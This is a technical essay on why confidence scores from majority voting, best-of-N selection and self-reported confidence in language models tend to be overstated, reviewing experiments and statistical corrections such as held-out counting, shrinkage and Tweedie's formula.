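When a system chooses an answer by majority vote and reports the vote share as its confidence, it uses the same number to select the answer and to report its confidence, as in best-of-N. The winner's share of the sample tends to exceed the rate at which the model gives that answer, which is a winner's curse. Drawing more samples removes this error. The vote share can also mislead because an answer the model gives most of the time can be wrong, and drawing more samples doesn't fix that.

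### Why the winning share is too high

If a model answered one question an unlimited number of times, each answer would settle at a true frequency. Let m be the most common answer and π its true frequency. In a sample of n answers, m's share averages π. The winning share is at least as large as m's share in every sample, because the winner is whichever answer has the largest share. Therefore

E[winning share] ≥ E[share of m] = π

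The winning share is strictly higher on average if another answer has any chance of beating m. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, because the maximum of several numbers is a convex function, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average.

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. Five samples split 5–0 with probability 2/32, 4–1 with probability 10/32 and 3–2 with probability 20/32. The average winning share is

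(2 × 100% + 10 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 32 = 69%

although the model gives each answer only 50% of the time. With 50 samples, the average winning share is about 56%. For a two-way tie, the excess is roughly 0.4/√n, so four times as many samples halve it.

The excess is much smaller when one answer is clearly more common. In the next table, the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and a coin toss settles ties.

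| Samples | Average winning share | Accuracy if the 60% answer is right | Accuracy if the 40% answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 70% | 68% | 32% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 92% | 8% |
| no limit | 60% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the 60% answer is right on 60% of such questions, so that the vote share would be perfectly calibrated with unlimited samples. With five samples, accuracy is 54% and the average share is 70%, a confidence gap of about 17 points. With 50 samples, the gap is 2 points. The whole gap comes from the small sample, which inflates the winning share and makes the less common answer win more often.

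In majority voting, the average winning share starts at 100% with one sample and never rises as the system draws more, whereas the winning score in best-of-N rises with the number of candidates. The winner's curse in voting is therefore worst for systems that take few samples. It is also large when answers scatter widely. If a model gives five different answers in five attempts, the top share is 20%, even if the model would almost never give any of those answers again.

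### Counting votes on fresh samples

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, compare two ways of measuring the winner's vote share. A language model first groups the answers by meaning, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The usual *same-sample* estimate uses the same answers to pick the winner and to count its votes. The *held-out* estimate picks the winner from one batch of answers and measures its share in a second batch. The system returns the same answer with either estimate, but the reported share differs.

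On average, the held-out estimate equals the frequency of the answer the system returns, because the second batch was not used to choose that answer. It on average underestimates π, the frequency of the most common answer, because the answer chosen from the first batch is sometimes a less common one.

The two biases have simple approximate formulas when two answers are close rivals. Let Δ be the difference between their true frequencies and w the sum of those frequencies. In a sample of n answers, the difference between their shares averages Δ, with a standard deviation of about √(w/n). Define z = Δ / √(w/n), the number of standard deviations by which the more common answer leads. Then

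same-sample bias = √(w/n) × [φ(z) − z Φ(−z)]

held-out bias = −√(w/n) × z Φ(−z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. This probability is roughly the chance that the less common answer wins the vote. When it does, the same-sample estimate exceeds the more common answer's vote share by the winner's lead, and the held-out estimate falls short of π by Δ on average. Subtracting the held-out estimate's bias from the same-sample estimate's bias leaves √(w/n) × φ(z), the amount by which the ordinary vote share overstates the returned answer's true frequency.

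Suppose a model gives one answer 45% of the time and another 35%, and spreads the rest over many rare answers. With 50 samples in each batch, z is about 0.8. The winning share averages 46.5% and the held-out share 42.9%. The winning share is therefore only 1.5 points above the most common answer's frequency, but 3.7 points above the average frequency of the answer returned.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues aim to estimate the frequency of the most common answer. For that target, the held-out estimate has the smaller bias only when z is below about 0.61. But a user cares about the answer they received, and the held-out estimate of that answer's frequency is unbiased no matter how close the vote was.

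### Results on five commercial models

The researchers drew 50 answers per question from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning), and Mistral Large. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert-level questions in many subjects), and PopQA (questions about little-known people and things). GPT-5.4 grouped the answers by meaning. Each cell gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, first for the same-sample share and then for the held-out share.

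| Model | SimpleQA | HLE | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.8, 17.9 | 47.0, 45.2 | 27.2, 26.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.3, 34.5 | 45.7, 44.0 | 39.7, 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18.1, 17.2 | 53.6, 52.3 | 31.3, 30.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.5, 34.9 | 59.8, 58.4 | 31.3, 30.2 |
| Mistral Large | 52.2, 51.2 | 68.7, 67.5 | 48.0, 47.4 |

Held-out counting lowered the error in all 15 cases, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. That alone is weak evidence of a winner's curse, because almost any reduction in confidence would help models this overconfident. The differences are more convincing because they varied roughly as the formula predicts. When the top two answers were about 9 points apart, the two calibration errors differed by 5.3 to 5.5 points, compared with a predicted 4.7. When the answers were about 20 points apart, the errors differed by 1.5 to 1.8 points, compared with a predicted 2.1 to 2.3. When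 the top two answers were close, the difference also shrank at nearly the predicted rate as the number of samples grew.

The experiment probably slightly overstates the curse at 50 samples. It calculated the same-sample share from all 50 answers but calculated the held-out share by splitting them into two batches of 25, and picking a winner from 25 answers is less reliable.

Even so, the winner's curse explains very little of these errors. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's winning answers averaged an 83.5% vote share but were right only 48.2% of the time. Held-out counting removed 0.7 points of that 35-point gap. The rest is overconfidence that would remain with unlimited samples.

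### When most samples are wrong

Taking more votes makes a system more likely to return the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, accuracy falls. In the last column of the 60/40 table, it drops from 40% with one sample to 8% with 50, while the vote share settles at 60%. Li and Long (2026) prove in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that a vote converges exponentially fast on the most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. They found that a wrong answer got more votes than the right one on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems, for both GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

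Small models have the same problem on hard science questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single samples with votes over 64 samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. These counts include tiny losses, such as a fall from 2% to zero. Overall accuracy still rose, by 2.7 points for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama, because of large gains on a minority of questions. More worryingly, in the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Llama did worse in this group than in its lowest-agreement group.

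*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the most detailed audit. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each ran OpenAI models on an assigned set of questions, drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1. They collected 265,000 answers to 394 questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The table gives the main GPQA results. In the third row, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

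| Model | Average vote share | Majority accuracy | ECE (points) | Wrong answers among those with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 36 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 30 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 79% | 58% | 22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 41 | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the largest of the three models and its samples agreed with each other the most, but it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. On 77% of the GPQA questions, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Its samples agreed less on AIME, but it was still overconfident, with an average vote share of 46% and an accuracy of 17%.

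The winner's curse can't account for this gap. With 50 samples, chance would inflate the winning share by only about 7 points even if four options were equally common, and GPT-4.1's average gap between vote share and accuracy on GPQA was 41 points. Answers that at least 80% of samples agreed on were right 52% of the time, a gap of at least 28 points. The standard error of an 80% share is less than 6 points with 50 samples, so more than 20 points of that gap would remain even if every one of those shares were too high by a full standard error.

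Different participants also got the same wrong answers. On 28% of GPQA questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement among the samples, but at most 30% of the samples were correct. Chance in sampling would rarely produce the same result for every participant. But some of these questions seem to have ambiguous wording or an incorrect answer key, which would make the models look worse than they are.

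The participants did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with dated versions, drawing 20 answers to each of 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had a higher average vote share than GPT-4.1 mini, 89% against 82%, and both models were right 48% of the time. A smaller check on newer models used 10 samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average vote share of 94% and an accuracy of 58%. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 36% of Opus's were wrong, compared with 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The difference between the two Claude models is uncertain because this check covered only 48 questions and the sampling temperature could not be controlled.

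Agreement was still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the audit's data, stopping at a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without changing accuracy. But the vote share at that point is biased upward, because a system that stops when one answer is far ahead will often stop during a lucky run for that answer. This adds to the winner's curse.

### Why the samples agree

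Independent samples can agree on a wrong answer because the model prefers that answer each time. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this explanation on Ding's data. For each question, they took one run of 50 answers in which the majority was wrong. From the other runs on that question, they estimated how often the model was right and how often it gave each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies and measured how strongly those votes agreed when the majority was wrong.

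The simulated agreement was 81% to 93% of the real agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The researchers also ran five open-weight models, drawing 32 answers per question in each of four runs. For these models, the simulated agreement matched the real agreement almost completely on both benchmarks.

Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, so the preferred wrong answer may have varied from run to run, while the open-weight models all ran under one fixed procedure. This difference could explain the shortfall on AIME, so the shortfall does not show that GPT-4.1 models err in a different way. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between runs, the simulation more than made up the shortfall. A stable preference for a wrong answer therefore explains most of the agreement, and drawing more samples only measures that preference more precisely.

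On multiple-choice questions, a model may favor an answer partly because of its position. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though 48 questions are too few to measure the drop precisely. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of its content. A system could count votes across shuffled orders so that a preference for a position isn't mistaken for confidence in the content.

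Asking a second model doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both models missed (71%). The rate expected by chance was 38%, given how often each model chose each wrong option. Shared training material or errors in the answer key could cause the extra agreement.

Ding's audit did not include models trained to reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Switching it on doesn't change a model's weights, so training and size can't explain any difference. Althoubi drew eight answers per problem on five benchmarks and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised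 this chance in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. For the larger model on MATH-500, it rose from 30% to 49%.

Higher accuracy alone could produce this effect, because the problems a better model still gets wrong may be ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The increase was nearly the same, and it appeared in all nine comparisons with enough problems to test.

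Reasoning also reduced the average proportion of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. Agreement remained a good guide to which answers were right, but it was slightly less reliable with reasoning on, which makes a wrong majority harder to detect from its vote share. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance that a right answer had more agreement than a wrong one was 95% without reasoning and 92% with it.

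Althoubi tested seven methods of giving more weight to votes that seem more confident, using eight models and five benchmarks. Weighted voting was not significantly more accurate than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations, and the two gave the same result 98.5% of the time. Weighting can't select a right answer that no sample contains, and it rarely selects one that only one or two of eight samples contain.

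### When vote share is close to calibrated

Some models' vote shares match their accuracy well. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers per question. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, including SimpleQA. Nearly all the *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones.

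The way base models learn explains why their vote shares can be calibrated. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its top answer 70% of the time, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of the top answer slightly less likely on those questions would improve the model's predictions of its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that vote shares are calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that training makes any such adjustment that is easy to learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will divide.

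The argument doesn't cover models that work through a problem step by step, because they usually can't predict the final answer's distribution before they start. It also doesn't cover models trained to earn a reward rather than to predict text. The experimental results were consistent with both limits. Models tuned to follow instructions were mostly overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained further on comparisons between answers. In another test, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict how a model's answers would divide, and vote shares were better calibrated where the add-on predicted well.

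Instruction tuning doesn't always ruin calibration. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) sampled 10 answers per question from instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. They report calibration errors for vote share of 7.6 points on MATH and 4.4 points on TriviaQA. For reasoning models, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that vote share tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that vote share is not a probability of being correct.

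These errors are far smaller than the commercial models' errors of 18 to 52 points on SimpleQA. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. SimpleQA selected questions that earlier OpenAI models found hard, and models often share mistakes, so many of these questions should have a popular wrong answer. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because base models were well calibrated on SimpleQA too.

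Calibration also depends on the sampling temperature. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but many systems use a lower setting. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. The same answer is still the most common, so with many samples accuracy stays about the same while the vote share rises by 9 points. A vote share calibrated at one temperature will therefore usually be miscalibrated at another.

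### When vote share is too low

Vote share understates how likely the winning answer is to be correct when the right answer usually wins but with only a modest share of the votes. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models reasoning step by step on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right even though many individual attempts were wrong. The wrong attempts reached different answers, so they lowered the winner's share without any one wrong answer getting many votes.

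Vote share can understate accuracy on easy problems and overstate it on hard ones, because the most common answer is nearly always right when problems are easy and often wrong when they are hard. Instruction-tuned models reasoning step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on a set made up mostly of competition problems. A single correction fitted on both sets together could leave the models miscalibrated on each.

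Singer and colleagues prove that, as the number of independent voters grows, vote share becomes calibrated only if the voters are, on average, always right. In the earlier example of voters who are each right 70% of the time, adding voters takes the winner's accuracy towards 100% while its share stays near 70%, so the share is underconfident. However, the theorem assumes that the voters' accuracy is the same on every question with the same correct label. A language model's accuracy varies widely between questions, and on some of them its most common answer is wrong. If the winning answer is wrong on 30% of the questions where it has a 70% vote share, that share is exactly calibrated. The results for base models can therefore be consistent with the theorem.

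Correcting the winner's curse makes confidence worse when vote share is already too low. Suppose a model gives the right answer 70% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time on every question. With five samples, the winning answer has an average share of 75% and is right 84% of the time. If its votes were counted on fresh samples instead, its average share would be 63%. That is a better estimate of how often the model gives that answer, but as confidence that the answer is correct, it is about 20 points too low, compared with 9 for the original share.

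## Choosing by the model's own confidence, and asking again after the choice

A plain vote does not use the model's confidence in each sample. Other selection methods keep the sample the model gives the highest confidence. They need no external verifier, but the same model writes and judges the answers, so one misconception can produce both a wrong answer and a high score for it.

### How self-certainty works

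Kang and colleagues' self-certainty is higher when the model's next-token probabilities are more sharply peaked. For an answer n tokens long and a vocabulary of V tokens,

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) × Σ_i Σ_j log(V × p_ij)

where p_ij is the probability of token j at position i. If all tokens are equally likely, the score is 0. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The score has no upper limit. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally, so the score depends mostly on how improbable the unlikely tokens are.

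Kang and colleagues tested how accurately the score picks answers but did not test whether it is calibrated. To report a confidence, a developer would have to fit a map from scores to accuracy. A map fitted on single answers can fail after selection, just as a map fitted to a verifier's scores can.

One of their results looks like a winner's curse. On MATH, they grouped the samples by final answer and picked the answer with the highest average self-certainty. This rule was right 46.9% of the time with 8 samples but only 32.9% with 64. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them gave 59.1% and 63.5%, about the same as a plain vote. Averaging probably did worse because the average for an answer that appears once is much noisier than for one that appears forty times. More samples bring more of these one-off answers, and one of them often gets a high score by chance. The best method with 64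 samples reached 64.1% by giving each sample votes according to its rank, which limits the effect of any extreme score.

### Scores that track the question more than the answer

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four token-level scores, including a version of self-certainty, on five reasoning models. On every model, each score was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. With GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at the second task.

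Such a score hardly helps a selector choose the right answer, but choosing by it still raises the stated confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and that half the questions are easy. Its score is high for 80% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones, whether or not the answer is right. A single high-scoring answer is then right 78% of the time, and a low-scoring one 42%. A system that reports those two figures as its confidence is calibrated on single answers, but not on the highest-scoring of several.

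| Candidates | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 4 | 71% | 60% | 11 points |
| 16 | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

When a score carries no information about which answer is right, selection causes the whole gap and brings no benefit. This is the worst case for a score of this kind. Real scores usually carry some information, but GPT-OSS-20B comes close to the worst case.

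Token-level scores also depend on the form of the text. Zhou and colleagues found that models are more certain of digits, symbols and punctuation than of words, and more certain of the end of a word than of its beginning. A solution may therefore score higher because it contains more formulas. The information about correctness was concentrated near the end of the response, and for four of the five models, the tokens of the final answer best separated right answers from wrong ones.

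The researchers used the model's early certainty to decide how many samples to draw and its late certainty to weight the votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a plain vote over 256 samples, and used 17.6% as many tokens. The reduction in tokens came from the early signal, while the benefit of weighting varied between models.

### Written confidence before any selection

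A selector can also ask the model to state its confidence in each candidate as a percentage. These percentages are often too high even when the model gives only one answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that most stated confidences fall between 80% and 100% and are multiples of 5. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which covers models from six labs, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The share drops to about 50% under a different grading method.

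In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. The models did not choose among candidates, yet their calibration errors on PopQA were 49 and 57 points. The researchers traced much of the overconfidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting those components while the model rated its confidence cut the errors to about 11 and 2 points.

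Part of the problem may be that mentioning a claim makes a model more likely to accept it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and also 60% confident that he was born in 1990. On SimpleQA, the calibration error of the models' confidence in their own answers was 54.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

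A model's self-reported confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the alternatives. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested models that grade students' work and found an average calibration error of 16.6 points for self-reported confidence, 22.9 for agreement among samples, and 23.5 for token probabilities.

Researchers have to subtract this baseline before they can attribute any overconfidence to selection. They may also find little inflation, because confidence that starts near 100% has little room to rise. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) abandoned a best-of-N test with written confidence because the model gave 100% confidence to 93% of the selected answers and 95% to the rest, regardless of difficulty or correctness. If the other candidates had similar ratings, picking the highest-rated answer was close to picking at random.

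### Three ways to get the final number

After a system picks a candidate, it can report the score that led to the choice, ask for a new assessment of that candidate alone, or ask for a new assessment with all the candidates shown.

Reporting the winning score as the final confidence removes none of its error. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that does this, using the highest confidence among the valid candidates. Arbuzov points out that the overstatement depends on the score's whole error, including the part that stays the same from one occasion to the next.

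Asking the model again about the winner alone removes only the part of the error that varies between askings. In the earlier example of sixteen programs, the winner scored 25 points above the mean, and 12.5 of those points were error. Suppose half of the error variance is chance variation between askings and half is a stable misjudgment of the candidate. A new score would then be, on average, about 19 points above the mean, still about 6 points too high. If the model gives the same score every time, asking again removes none of the error.

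An error that comes from a misconception is stable, so asking the model again, however many times, would tend to confirm it. In a study of overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and then asked for its confidence. In some cases where the model had been confident in its wrong answer, it was much less confident in the correct one.

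Asking the model again can also add bias if the prompt presents the winner as the model's own answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models identical answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Presenting the winner as the user's suggestion is an easy way to reduce this bias.

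Hiding the first choice may help too. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave models advice after they had answered a question. The models changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when it was hidden.

Showing the model all the candidates gives it information that the winning score may lack. If sixteen attempts reached nine different answers, the question is probably hard, and a good judge would lower its confidence in all of them. But if every candidate rests on the same misconception, nothing in the list contradicts it.

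There is mixed evidence on whether models make good use of several answers at once. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that Xiong and colleagues reduced calibration error by asking for several guesses with a probability for each. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's main results, a prompt of this kind had a lower calibration error than asking about a single answer in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and a higher one in the other three. These prompts had the model list its own guesses instead of judging answers supplied to it, so they only approximately test the third method.

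Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue for asking about each answer separately. A model that sees all the options can make its percentages add up to 100% by arithmetic, which hides its uncertainty. Separate questions might give 90%, 60% and 30% for three incompatible answers, a total of 180%. Dividing by the total lowers the first figure to 50%. Their method applies this division to alternatives that the model generates, and gives less weight to alternatives that overlap or don't contradict the main answer. It cut the SimpleQA errors to 16.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 10.5 for Gemini. Averaging the result with the share of samples that agreed with the answer cut both errors to about 9 points.

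They didn't test the method on winners, but it should help because the total reflects the confidence in the rival answers. It doesn't remove the luck in the winner's own confidence, though. *DirEAG* (2026) also combines several answers and their written confidences, collected with prompts that range from cautious to highly confident. It then calibrates the result to estimate the probability that the selected answer is correct.

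### Reasoning about the winner

A new assessment might be more reliable if the model did more reasoning before giving it. Zhuang and colleagues tested what they call *select-then-think* systems, which choose a candidate and then reason. Across ten settings, with ordinary calibration and the largest number of candidates, the final confidence was still 2.1 to 7.3 points too high. Fitting the calibration on answers that had gone through the same procedure brought the gap to between −1.4 and +0.7 points.

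The remaining overconfidence is to be expected if some errors in the first score persist after the reasoning. In the researchers' AutoThink models, the same weights produce both the quick assessment and the one after reasoning, so a misjudgment can easily carry over from the first to the second.

Selection may not explain the whole gap. Reasoning can cause overconfidence by itself. With no selection, the 4-billion-parameter model was well calibrated before reasoning and 4.0 points overconfident after it. Ordinary calibration should remove most of that overconfidence, but the published range covers only the largest N, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap existed with one candidate.

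The results for error limits leave the same uncertainty. With a limit of 10%, the answers accepted by ordinary thresholds for the 9-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 22.2% with two candidates, 18.6% with four and 15.8% with eight. The error rate exceeded the limit at every N, but by less as N grew. The winners may have been correct more often as N grew, leaving fewer errors to accept, and this could have outweighed any growth in the winner's curse.

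### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have selected answers by written confidence, varied the number of candidates and compared the winners' confidence with their accuracy. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) come closest in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They drew one to eight samples from three reasoning models on 17 tasks, chose an answer by majority vote, and averaged the written confidence of the samples that gave it. In mathematics, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 71% with one sample to 81% with eight. When they averaged written confidence with vote share, that chance reached 84% with two samples.

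These figures measure ranking, not calibration, so they can't show whether the confidence is inflated. The vote also chose the answer without using the written confidence numbers, and averaging those numbers reduces the effect of any one that is high by chance.

Lovén and colleagues varied the number of candidates, N, from 1 to 32, but they measured confidence with token probabilities after giving up on written confidence, and their selector had access to the correct answers. It favored candidates whose confidence was close to the truth, and in most runs it also gave a bonus for confidence above a threshold. Without the bonus, selecting from 32 candidates halved the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The researchers take this as evidence that selection alone doesn't cause miscalibration. That conclusion doesn't extend to deployed systems, because their selectors don't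 have the correct answer and so can't use it to pick the candidate whose confidence fits best.

Much of the data for a proper test may already exist, since Del and colleagues collected ten answers per question, each with a written confidence. The test would keep the highest-rated of N answers, break ties at random, and obtain the final confidence in each of the three ways. It would also run the same prompts on one randomly picked answer from each set. The difference between the confidence gaps for the chosen and random answers would measure the inflation from selection, excluding the baseline and any bias from the wording. Repeating each assessment several times would separate chance variation from stable misjudgment. The model would also need to rate its confidence on a finer scale than multiples of 5, because frequent ties would make the selection nearly random and could hide a winner's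 curse.

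## Statistical corrections for the score of a winner

A system can return the highest-scoring candidate but report a lower, more accurate score for it. Statisticians have several ways to calculate this score, which rely on different assumptions and correct different errors.

Suppose a model has written sixteen programs for one task. A judge, which is another language model, reads each program and estimates the percentage of all reasonable tests that it would pass. The judge's estimates vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the developer calls it four times per program and averages the results, which halves the noise to 10 points. The sixteen averages are

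75, 70, 65, 62, 58, 56, 52, 51, 49, 48, 44, 42, 38, 35, 30, 25

The programs' mean score is 50, and the system returns the program that scored 75. For now, we assume that the judge's only error is random variation between calls.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each score towards the average. Suppose the true pass rates T follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and each score X equals T plus normal noise with standard deviation e. By Bayes' rule, the density of T given X is proportional to

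exp( −(T − m)² / 2s² − (X − T)² / 2e² )

Expanding the squares and collecting the terms in T gives another normal distribution, with

mean = m + h²(X − m), where h² = s² / (s² + e²)

variance = s²e² / (s² + e²)

The weight h² is the reliability. If s and e are both 10 points, h² is one half, so the winner's estimated pass rate is 62.5%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage preserves their order and the same program wins. If the noise differs between scores, shrinkage can change the winner. Suppose the developer had called the judge sixteen times about the runner-up, so that its score of 70 had only 5 points of noise. The score's reliability would be 0.8 and the program's estimated pass rate would be 66%, so the system should return the runner-up.

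### Estimating the spread and the noise

A developer rarely knows s in advance. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the prior from the scores themselves, so nobody has to label any program as correct or incorrect. In the example, the variance among the four calls about a program averages 400, so the noise variance of a four-call average is 400/4 = 100. The sixteen averages have a variance of about 200. Subtracting the noise variance leaves about 100 for the real differences between programs, so s is about 10.

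When all candidates are tested on the same questions, only the noise they don't share should be subtracted. Hu and Tang estimate the variance of this unshared noise by taking the difference between two candidates' results on each question, then dividing half the variance of that difference by the number of questions. In their experiments with rewritten instructions, the winners' measured advantages on 16 questions were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6 points.

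That result averages over many winners. The reliability estimated from a single run with 16 questions had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main difficulty is estimating the true spread from only a few candidates. Even if the developer in the example knew the noise exactly, the estimated reliability would range from 0 to 0.73 across 95% of similar sets of sixteen programs. The correction could therefore shrink a winner's 25-point lead to anywhere from 0 to 18 points. With only four programs, the estimated spread would be zero about a third of the time.

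García Rasines and Young (2022), in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference*, review an older estimator that has the same form. The James–Stein estimator, with the mean taken as known, multiplies each of p scores' distance from the mean by

1 − (p − 2)e² / Σ(X_i − m)²

For the sixteen programs, this factor is 0.53, which gives an estimate of 63.3% for the winner. For three or more candidates, James–Stein estimates have a smaller total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. But the guarantee covers only the total error over all sixteen programs, so the estimate for the winner alone can be less accurate than its raw score.

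Treating the estimated reliability as exact also makes the result look too certain. García Rasines and Young give a correction by the statistician Carl Morris that widens the winner's 95% interval from ±14 points to ±17. With four candidates and the same estimated reliability and lead, the interval would be ±27 points, wider than the raw score's ±20.

A developer can get a better estimate by taking the spread and noise from scores on many questions, and the average mainly from the question at hand. This assumes that candidates differ by about the same amount on every question. Shrinking towards one overall average would ignore the question's difficulty and, as in the earlier example, overestimate the best of sixteen answers.

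If the judge can score a whole batch too high or too low, the batch's average needs its own correction. Hu and Tang's formula separately shrinks the winner's lead over its batch and the batch's lead over the usual average. If half of the noise variance in the example is common to all sixteen programs, the formula keeps two-thirds of the first lead but only about a tenth of the second. It keeps so little of the second because Hu and Tang assume that every batch has the same expected true value. If some tasks are easier than others, more of a high batch average is real.

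### Tweedie's formula

Normal shrinkage reduces every lead by the same proportion, which is wrong if the true values don't follow a normal distribution. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) simulated choosing neighbourhoods by their estimated economic mobility. Normal empirical Bayes corrections reduced the winners' bias but did not eliminate it.

Tweedie's formula keeps the assumption of normal noise but allows the true values to have any distribution. Let f(x) be the density of scores at x. It averages the noise curve over all possible true values, and differentiating it gives

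f′(x) = f(x) × (E[T | x] − x) / e²

Rearranging gives the formula:

E[T | x] = x + e² × d/dx log f(x)

Where scores become rarer as they get higher, the last term is negative and lowers the estimate. If the scores in the example follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and variance 200, the slope of log f at 75 is −25/200. Multiplying this slope by the noise variance of 100 gives −12.5, the same correction as before.

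Tweedie's formula and normal shrinkage give different results when the true values form groups. Suppose 80% of programs contain a serious bug and pass 40% of tests, while the other 20% have no serious bug and pass 80%. With 10 points of noise, Tweedie's formula turns a score of 60 into 48 and a score of 75 into 80. The higher score goes up because almost every program that scores 75 has no serious bug. Normal shrinkage with the same mean and spread would give 57 and 67.

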